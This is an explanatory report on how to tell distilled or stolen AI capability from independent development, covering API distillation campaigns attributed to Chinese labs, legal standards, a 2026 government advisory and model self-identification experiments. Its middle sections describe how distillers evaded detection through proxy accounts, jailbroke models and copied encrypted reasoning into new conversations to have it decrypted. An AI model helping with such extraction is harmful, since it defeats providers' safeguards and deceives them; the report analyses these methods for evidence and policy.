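# Evidence that could distinguish stolen AI capability from independent development

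## What could be taken from an AI lab, and what counts as independent development?

Companies that build large AI models often accuse one another of copying. The accusation usually follows the release of a strong model by a company that observers had thought was well behind, and the dispute is over whether that company did the work itself or took something from a competitor. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of building its model Kimi K3 with the help of Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Within a day researchers replied that the evidence was missing, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3 (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).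 By October Republican and Democratic lawmakers were proposing federal guidance on this kind of copying (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

An AI lab holds several different things worth taking, and a rival can acquire some of them legally. People on both sides still tend to talk about "capability" as a single thing that a rival either stole or did not.

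### How developers build a large language model

A large language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Its behavior depends on its weights, an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, including much of the public internet. It picks up facts, grammar and the patterns of computer code, but is still a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model worked examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, they give it hard problems and reward it for solving them, which strengthens the strategies that succeed.

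All this work produces a file of model weights. For a leading model, the file is probably several terabytes, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Anyone who has the file can run, alter and build on the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Most leading American companies therefore keep the weights to themselves and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its reply. Many also hide the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers, because a competitor could train on that too.

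### What a rival can take, and how

A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything at once. The thefts that Toner listed in April 2026 involved only ingredients for building models, not the weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods and know-how that may be only a sentence or two long. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American labs. Toner thought much of it could probably help train advanced models.

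Distillation lets a developer copy capability without a break-in. The developer sends prompts to somebody else's model (the teacher), collects the replies, and trains its own model (the student) on them. The original technique was narrower. In 2015, Google researchers trained a small model to match the whole probability distribution of a large one. If the teacher gives "Paris" a 90% chance of being the next word and "Lyon" 4%, the student learns both figures. APIs do not expose the information this requires, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI pointed out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), so what people now call distillation is mostly training on text written by a stronger model.

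CNAS describes four ways a distiller can use the teacher model. The distiller can have it write problems and solutions, extract its hidden reasoning, use it to remove errors from existing data, or use it to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The last two uses pass on little of the teacher's wording, so a test that looks for the teacher's style in the student's answers will probably miss them.

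Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner gives the example of Google, which makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Distillation becomes adversarial when a developer does it against the owner's terms or through disguised access. Even then, it cannot copy a whole model. Toner told the senators that distillation works only as one part of a larger training process, where it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases but not the rest.

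Much of what a lab knows reaches its competitors without any wrongdoing. Researchers take their experience with them when they change employers, and labs publish papers. Some labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download and learn from. Nvidia, for example, distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models, as Lambert noted in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026). The public web also contains a lot of chatbot text, so a new model can learn from older ones during pre-training even if nobody meant to copy them. This is called contamination.

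These channels make it harder to tell which earlier models a model was built from or trained on. If one lab distils Claude through false accounts and then publishes its own weights, a second lab can distil from that published model without deceiving anybody, and its model may still contain traces of Claude. No lab works from nothing, so independent development means building from one's own work and from published or licensed knowledge, without taking anything by breach or deception.

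### Espionage, breach of contract and lawful learning

American law makes nearly the same distinction. The U.S. Code (2021) counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage among the "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret, and it excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. Stealing weights, confidential documents or private datasets is therefore improper. A lab may lawfully hire an engineer for her skill, but it may not induce her to bring her old employer's secrets.

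Under the U.S. Code, stealing trade secrets is economic espionage only if the taker intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its instrumentality or agent. In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding intended or knew of a benefit to China's government, but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

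The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* treats lawful reverse engineering as a valid defence, but not the claim that the defendant could have discovered the secret that way. So although a lab's talent makes independent development more probable, it does not excuse a documented theft.

Distillation through an API falls somewhere between theft and lawful learning. Anthropic's usage policy and terms of service prohibit illicit distillation, so a customer who uses Claude to train a competing model breaks a contract. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, reads the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* to mean that breaking a provider's terms is not generally a computer crime. However, a distiller who returns under false credentials after the provider cuts off access could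 face liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

People who call distillation theft argue that the distiller gets cheaply, and by deceit, what the owner spent heavily to create. CNAS adds that the method circumvents the defences American companies have built around their weights. The accusers also have some support in the statute, since opening accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation, but they have trouble naming the secret that the distiller acquires. Sokhansanj argues that copyright does not fit, because distillation copies no software code and a model's outputs have no human author. Patents do not fit either, he says, and ordinary answers are hardly secret when anyone with an account can get them. He concedes that hidden reasoning would be different but saw no evidence, in July 2026, that distillers were obtaining it. His case is weakest here, because Anthropic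 had reported in February that Moonshot was trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and has since changed its API to block a technique that it calls common in industrial-scale distillation. Lambert objects to the jailbreaking (tricking a model past its restrictions) and the false identities, but not to distillation itself, which he calls an industry standard. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly." Sokhansanj replies to the complaint about free-riding that the leading labs themselves drew on open-source software, published research and the shared body of human writing. Critics of the theft label have the better legal argument about ordinary outputs, but not about disguised access or extracted reasoning, so using one word for all of these obscures a legal difference.

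### Access, use and contribution

An accusation of copying usually combines three separate claims: that the rival obtained something (access), that it trained with what it obtained (use), and that some stated part of its model's performance is due to that material (contribution).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding millions of exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. It also claimed that the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The evidence it described, such as network addresses and details attached to requests, is mostly about access to Claude. Some of it is about how the labs used the exchanges, such as a match in timing between MiniMax's traffic and its public product plans. The paper did not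 measure how much the exchanges contributed to the labs' advances.

Access alone can be a crime. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* quotes Ding's lawyer telling the jury, of Google's documents, "He never used them, he never transferred them". The jury still convicted Ding of theft, and nobody had to show that the documents had improved any Chinese model. One lab's work can also contribute to another's without any offence, as when a lab learns from a published paper.

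Contribution is also the hardest claim to establish. According to CNAS, which regards adversarial distillation as a serious strategic threat, the direct test would be to train the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outside analysts don't have the starting model, its training data, or the distilled data, and two full-scale runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

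That leaves estimates, and they differ. Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, a model his institute built. He judged that so much data could meaningfully improve post-training but would not call it crucial, partly because a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student model worse, and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning has to run on the student's own attempts. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at Zyphra, which itself distils from other models, similarly argues that the distilled data mostly gives a cold start and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning.

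CNAS gives a reason to think that a head start matters more than this. A model with better fine-tuning solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it has more successes to learn from, and the gains compound. CNAS also argues that well-funded firms in a fierce market would be making a remarkable mistake by using distillation if it did not help. This is a fair argument that distillation helps, but not evidence of how much. The benefit probably varies from lab to lab. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* suggests that the smaller independent labs rely on distillation more than the big technology companies do.

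Toner judges from the public record that distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit, but that its share in their progress is unclear and it is unlikely to be the main factor. Even Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), whose author wants sanctions on the labs, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any one of them.

### What a sign is worth

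Since outsiders cannot run the decisive experiment, they argue from signs: a burst of suspicious traffic, a model that gives a rival's name as its own, an error that two models share. How far a sign should move anyone depends on two quantities. The base rate is how common copying is among comparable cases, before anybody looks at the sign. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if there was copying than if there was not. In terms of odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

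odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one comparable model in ten is a copy, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of copies and 40% of independently developed models. Among 100 such models, 8 of the 10 copies and 36 of the 90 independent ones would show the sign, so a model that shows it has an 8 in 44 chance of being a copy, or about 18%. The sign has a likelihood ratio of 2 (80 divided by 40), which raises the odds of copying from 1:9 to 2:9. An observer who knew only that 80% of copies show the sign would take it for strong proof.

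The base rate has to match the specific claim. The odds that a lab trained on some output of a competitor's model may be high before any evidence comes in, given what Musk and Lambert say about the industry. If those odds were even, the same sign would raise the probability to 67%. The odds that a lab holds stolen weights start far lower.

Some signs have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they are almost useless as evidence. CNAS gives an example, against its own interest. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of technical work such as programming than on tests of abstract reasoning. Distillation could explain this pattern, because technical skill may be easier to extract, but so could a decision by Chinese developers to spend scarce resources on skills that customers will pay for. CNAS concludes that nobody can tell the two explanations apart without inside data.

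Interpreting any sign requires asking how often copying produces it, how often independent development produces it, and who could fake or hide it. The last question is easy to forget because the percentages don't account for it. A lab that distils can delete its teacher's name from the data before training. According to Anthropic, proxy services that resell access to Claude mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes the distillation harder to detect. The public case against the Chinese labs, meanwhile, has rested on disclosures by the companies that consider themselves the victims. Those companies see only part of the traffic. When a customer reaches Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, the request goes to the platform, and Anthropic may see little or none of it, according to CNAS.

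## What can account records, server logs and court cases prove?

A company that sells access to an AI model records which account sent each request, when, and from where. Most accusations of distillation start from these records, because distillation requires querying the teacher model. The records can prove that a competitor obtained outputs, and the content of the requests sometimes reveals the purpose, but they contain nothing about the competitor's own training runs.

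### How a provider traces requests to a rival

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so a Chinese lab that wants Claude's outputs has to hide its identity. It usually buys access from a proxy service that runs thousands of accounts under false names. To accuse a lab, Anthropic has to show that many accounts are coordinated and who is behind them.

Accounts that work together tend to have things in common. In DeepSeek's traffic, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It interpreted this as load balancing, or spreading requests over many accounts to get more of them through and avoid detection. Prompt wording can also link accounts. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt, in which the customer tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". A single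 request like that would seem ordinary, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Repetition alone is weak evidence, because any company that builds a product on Claude sends the same instructions repeatedly, though from its own account and under its own name.

Identifying who operated an account is harder. An IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, can tie an account to an office or a data centre, but a proxy service replaces the user's address with its own. Anthropic relied more on metadata, the details that a customer's software attaches to each request. It said that metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, but it did not publish the matching details. In some cases, other companies had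 seen the same actors on their own platforms.

A match with a named employee is the best evidence of this kind. Somebody could forge it, since the sender controls much of the data the software attaches, but a forger would need a reason to frame a particular engineer. The match does not show that the lab's leadership knew. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects on the day of Anthropic's announcement that DeepSeek's prompts very likely came from a small team that most of its training staff knew nothing about.

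Proxy services also make providers likely to overcount or undercount a lab's requests. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and also served unrelated customers, so a provider that attributes all of the network's requests to one lab will include other people's traffic. Counting only the requests whose metadata names the lab will miss any that the lab sent without that information.

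### The campaigns that American companies reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) to three Chinese labs, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions. The campaigns differed widely in size and purpose.

DeepSeek was responsible for over 150,000 exchanges. In some, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria for reinforcement learning. In others, DeepSeek gave Claude a completed answer and asked it to write out step-by-step reasoning that could have produced it. DeepSeek also asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. Few ordinary customers would want this combination of material, so the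 prompts are some evidence of what DeepSeek meant to do with the replies.

Moonshot had over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts of different types, or thousands per account. It concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps by using other software).

MiniMax used over 13 million exchanges to target Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This switch is weaker evidence than the match between the traffic and MiniMax's published product plans. Honest developers also change to a new model on its release day, but a proxy service's other customers would have had no reason to follow MiniMax's plans.

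In June Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, puts that campaign at over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September Anthropic published a much longer report, and accounts of its figures conflict. Winzheng's *Anthropic Publishes 154-Page Threat Report* (2026) gives more than 150 million exchanges for seven Chinese companies together, while ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes 151 million to a single Alibaba operation.

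The September report also contained a new kind of evidence. According to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and others sent Claude the conversations users had with the labs' own models, then trained those models on Claude's replies. If Anthropic can show such conversations in its logs, the attribution becomes much stronger, because few people besides the lab would have them. It would still not be certain. ClawBeat mentions labs buying transcripts from resellers, and a reseller that holds one lab's conversations could itself send them to Claude or sell them to a different lab.

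OpenAI has published less. In February it sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. According to the Taipei Times (2026), an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that masked their source, and that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect outputs automatically. The memo also mentioned "networks of unauthorised resellers" (quoted in Computer Weekly). Google also released information about distillation attempts, but Toner called Anthropic's February account the most detailed of the three.

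OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026), published on September 30, describes a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI saw the first activity at the start of July. On July 24 and 25 it counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which would be too few to trigger an alarm that looks for unusually busy accounts. By July 28, when OpenAI shut the campaign down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

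This matters for the legal argument over distillation because Sokhansanj wrote in July that he saw no evidence of distillers obtaining hidden reasoning. OpenAI has now described a way they could, and outside researchers reported a similar flaw to the company in August. The evidence about who did it is much weaker. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but gave no technical grounds for the attribution, and it was unsure whether the rest was related. It told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons. The traffic peaked only after the White House had accused Moonshot over Kimi K3, so most of it came too late to help that model.

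### What volume can show

The number of exchanges cited in an accusation means little without a comparison. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, Lambert writes that developers have typically used on the order of a million prompts, with high-quality answers, for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which he thinks distillation helps most. Compared with a million prompts, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about a seventh as many, Moonshot's total is more than three times as many, MiniMax's is 13 times, and Alibaba's, on the June figures, is nearly 29 times.

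Counting tokens gives a similar ranking. Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have collected roughly 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, at most a fifth of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. Lambert expected DeepSeek's campaign to have a negligible effect on its next model.

The comparison is rough because one exchange does not equal one training example. An agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task. At 30 exchanges per task, Moonshot's 3.4 million would amount to about 113,000 completed tasks, and a careful developer would discard some of those. Exchanges in which Claude only graded an answer contain little text to imitate.

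Some of the traffic may not have been distillation. If 300 engineers each sent Claude 200 requests a day through a coding agent to help them write software, they would pass 3.4 million requests in under two months. This would break Anthropic's rules on access from China, but it would not train a model. American agencies have since alleged that MiniMax did use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software work. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, and the repeated data-analyst prompt supports this. However, Anthropic did not publish how many of the 16 million exchanges fit that description.

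A small distillation campaign can still help a lab. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a lab moves into a subject where it has no data of its own, such as advanced physics problems on which American models are far ahead. Good answers from a stronger model then give the lab a starting point, and 150,000 might be plenty for one subject. The number of exchanges is therefore more useful for estimating the most a campaign could have contributed than for measuring what it did contribute. A few thousand exchanges could hardly account for a model's general ability, whereas 13 million might account for a lot of it or almost none. Even the upper limit is uncertain, because providers count only the exchanges they detect, and SCSP treats the published totals as lower bounds that nobody has independently verified.

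### The agencies' advisory and its dates

The American government took up the accusation on September 8, 2026, in a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Awareness would not mean that the government directed the extraction, and the agencies offered no public evidence of either.

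The agencies made a stronger claim than the companies about how much distillation contributed to the Chinese labs' development. They wrote that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the "critical core" of that development. Scale cannot show this, because even a much larger number of tokens would not show how much the labs' own pre-training and reinforcement learning achieved. The billions of tokens involved are also modest next to the 20 billion in a single open fine-tuning set. Five months earlier, Toner had used public information to judge that distillation was unlikely to be even the primary factor. The agencies may have better information than she did, but their passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot name models and skills without describing any accounts, payments or addresses.

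Some of what the agencies published can be checked, and the advisory's dates are a problem. The agencies wrote that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train "their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then. Two more, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match any product names. The agencies perhaps meant GPT-4.1 mini and nano, released in April 2025. The other eight all came out after R1.

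DeepSeek did, however, go on selling improved versions under the same names, and these explain part of the list.

| American models on the list | Release | Earliest DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Spring 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
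| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

If "R1 and V3" means the whole series, every model on the list could have been a teacher for some version. But either the agencies' time window or the list is still wrong, because nobody could have distilled GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 by the middle of 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not appear until the end of September.

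The passage on MiniMax contains a similar mistake. The agencies named Google's Gemini 3 Pro among the teachers of MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. MiniMax released an updated M2.1 in December, so here too the agencies were probably using one name for a series. They seem to have listed the American models that each lab's accounts had used and then attached the list to the lab's best-known products. Such careless drafting would be no reason to doubt that the accounts existed, but it does weaken the agencies' claims about which teacher's data went into which student.

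The list gives especially little support to the best-known accusation, that DeepSeek built the January 2025 version of R1 on reasoning stolen from American models. OpenAI itself had accused DeepSeek of tricking its API into revealing reasoning traces. The obvious source would have been o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, but o1 is not on the list. The only listed models old enough to have been used, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, did not produce hidden reasoning of that sort. The agencies, which say DeepSeek targeted reasoning capabilities for the original R1, may have left o1 out by mistake.

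### China's reply, and who can check the logs

China answered the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called on Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms on this pretext. In July the ministry had claimed that many American companies distil from Chinese models.

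Chen and Li also complained that the agencies had given no evidence, which is a fair criticism of the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The rest of the reply does not answer the accusation. Their point that distillation is common does not explain why a lab would need thousands of accounts under false names, and neither ministry addressed the accounts. An official denial is weak evidence anyway, because Beijing would probably have issued one whether or not the accusation was true. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, whose staff would know if it was true, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

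The accusers have interests in the dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the labs they accuse, some of which give their models away or sell access cheaply. Anthropic also supports export controls on advanced chips, and in its February announcement it argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. Rapid Chinese progress might otherwise suggest that the controls do not work, so Anthropic had a policy reason as well as a commercial one to attribute that progress to extraction. Officials published the advisory in the same month as planned talks between President Trump and President Xi. Companies on the other side also have interests. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a July letter, reported by Caixin Global, that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised extraction. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, and Meta publishes open-weight models and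 uses distillation to make them.

Anthropic's interest in the accusation does not make it false. Anthropic would lose credibility with regulators and customers if somebody showed that it had invented the 16 million exchanges. Several companies have separately accused the same labs, but those accusations are not fully independent. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs and with the authorities, and according to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the government's investigation. If three accusers have seen some of the same data, their claims are weaker evidence than three independent accusations would be.

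Outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and providers have some good reasons to withhold them. The logs contain customers' private text, and publishing the telltale details would show distillers what to remove. Providers could avoid both problems by showing the logs to an outside auditor. Toner recommended something similar to the Senate for safety information, with the auditor working inside the company under a non-disclosure agreement. The auditor could sample the attributed exchanges and check how many trace back to the accused lab.

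A lawsuit would test the evidence more rigorously, because the accused lab could challenge the logs and the court could order the lab to produce its training records. No court has yet examined the evidence behind the 2026 accusations. Caixin Global quotes a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance who thinks American companies chose lobbying over civil suits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

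### Break-ins and insiders

The best example of courts examining evidence of theft in the older sense is the case of the Google engineer Linwei Ding. In January 2026 he became, according to Toner, the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence could contest each document. The judge later threw out the espionage counts but let stand the theft counts, for files Ding took in 2022 and 2023, which shows how much a claim can shrink under that sort of examination.

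The theft verdict in the Ding case did not depend on whether the stolen files improved anyone's model, so it cannot settle that question. Even a lab that had the files would have needed Google's chips, or comparable ones, to get much out of them. The case therefore does not explain the quality of any Chinese model, because nobody has shown that the files contributed to one.

The intruder in the 2023 breach at OpenAI took algorithmic secrets, which are central to how a lab builds models. Toner did not name any lab that received them or describe any use of them. Use would be very hard to detect. A lab that learned from a stolen message which training method works would build the same model as a lab that worked it out or hired somebody who knew it. Neither model would have a teacher model's phrasing or mistakes, because no teacher model was involved. Access records may therefore be the only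 evidence of this kind of theft.

The data stolen from Mercor in the spring of 2026 is different because a lab would have to train on it to benefit, and passages from it might then appear in the model's answers. Toner said that much of the data could help train advanced models, but she did not say that any lab had trained on it. She testified only two weeks after the breach, too soon for the effect to appear in a finished model.

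## If a model gives a rival's name, was it trained on that rival?

Outsiders cannot inspect a provider's logs, but anyone can ask a model who made it. After Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, users found that it sometimes called itself Claude, and Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treated this as a signal that Moonshot had used Anthropic's data. That inference is sometimes right, but a model can also pick up a competitor's name from the public web, and Claude has called itself Qwen.

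### Where a model gets its name

A model has no access to its training history. When asked who made it, it continues the text with whatever name its training or instructions make most likely. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a model learns many human-like characters during pre-training, and post-training refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The developer has to give that character a name, either through worked examples or in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's text.

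A one-line instruction can often change the name a model gives. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, an experiment from July 2026, researchers added a line to the system prompts of seven models to assign them other identities. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and assigned identity, the model accepted the false identity at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi in all ten runs.

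Without instructions, a model tends to name the most famous assistant. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, another experiment from July 2026, measured this on the base version of OLMo-3-32B, which has only been pre-trained. The researchers asked it 22 questions about its identity, eight times each. It called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers, Claude in 4.0%, DeepSeek in 4.0% and Gemini in 2.3%. Its pre-training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. The GPT share rose to 45.5% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on a thousand human-written answers to everyday questions. The fine-tuning had taught it to behave like an assistant, and most of the text about assistants in its pre-training data concerned ChatGPT.

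### What DeepSeek told *Nature*

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, became known for calling itself ChatGPT. The company offered a partial explanation in 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper on R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. DeepSeek wrote that it pre-trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data on purpose, but that some pages held "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers" (quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*). V3 may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

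This is plausible, since the OLMo result shows that web text alone can lead a model to give a rival's name. Outsiders cannot check it, though, because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Both statements also leave out the non-reasoning answers that DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3 and partly reused for R1. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because the company had not fully accounted for the steps between V3 and R1. Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers would have produced the same wrong name.

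### Why deleting the name may not help

One commenter on the persona experiment doubted that simple copying could explain Kimi's answers, because Moonshot could easily have replaced "Claude" with its own model's name before training.

The OLMo researchers collected answers to the same everyday questions from several teacher models, removed every item that mentioned an AI model or lab, and fine-tuned base OLMo on a thousand of the remaining items. After training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, the model called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the rate at which it called itself GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

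The researchers' explanation involves both contamination and distillation. The web contains conversations in which a writer with Claude's style calls itself Claude, so a model that later learns to write in that style also takes on the name. To test whether style was responsible, they had another model rewrite Sonnet's answers in "caveman" English. This removed nearly all the effect in two of three models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect fell from 66 to 28 percentage points, so the content of the answers seems to matter too for that model. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the small differences are unreliable, but the jump from 2.8% to 52.8% is too large to be noise.

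The tuned models mostly named an older, better-known version instead of their real teacher. The answer "I am Claude" therefore cannot show which Claude was involved, so it does not support the White House's specific claim that Moonshot used Fable 5. The name also does not show how much else the student learned. After tuning, one Qwen model called itself Claude 40.3% of the time but still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers, while the real Claude hedged every time.

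### When the rival really is answering

A chatbot that gives a rival's name may be correct, because its operator may be passing requests to the rival's model. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them the replies. Anthropic put the total at nearly 300,000 requests in ten days, sent through 5,380 accounts that it considered fraudulent, with most going to its Opus models (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). It alleged that DeepSeek did the same for selected users who reached it through other companies' coding assistants. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours.

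If the allegation is true, some people who asked Kimi its name may have been talking to Claude. A tester can rule this out for an open-weight model by downloading and running the weights.

A harmless setup can also lead a model to give a rival's name. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) points out that Moonshot's API accepts software written for Claude. A programmer can therefore run Kimi inside a tool built for Claude, and if the tool's instructions tell the model that it is Claude, Kimi may well repeat this.

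### Cases in both directions

The first cases came soon after ChatGPT's release, and *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects several. Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to an OpenAI page for developers. iFlytek denied any copying and blamed overlapping training data. Google's Bard said in Chinese that Baidu had developed it, and gave the same answer when asked in English. Its successor, Gemini-Pro, also said in Chinese that it was Baidu's Wenxin.

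In December 2023 xAI's Grok refused a request because it would break OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said the company had accidentally picked up ChatGPT text from the web. That may well be true, but Musk later said in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology, which is a reason not to assume that such an explanation is complete.

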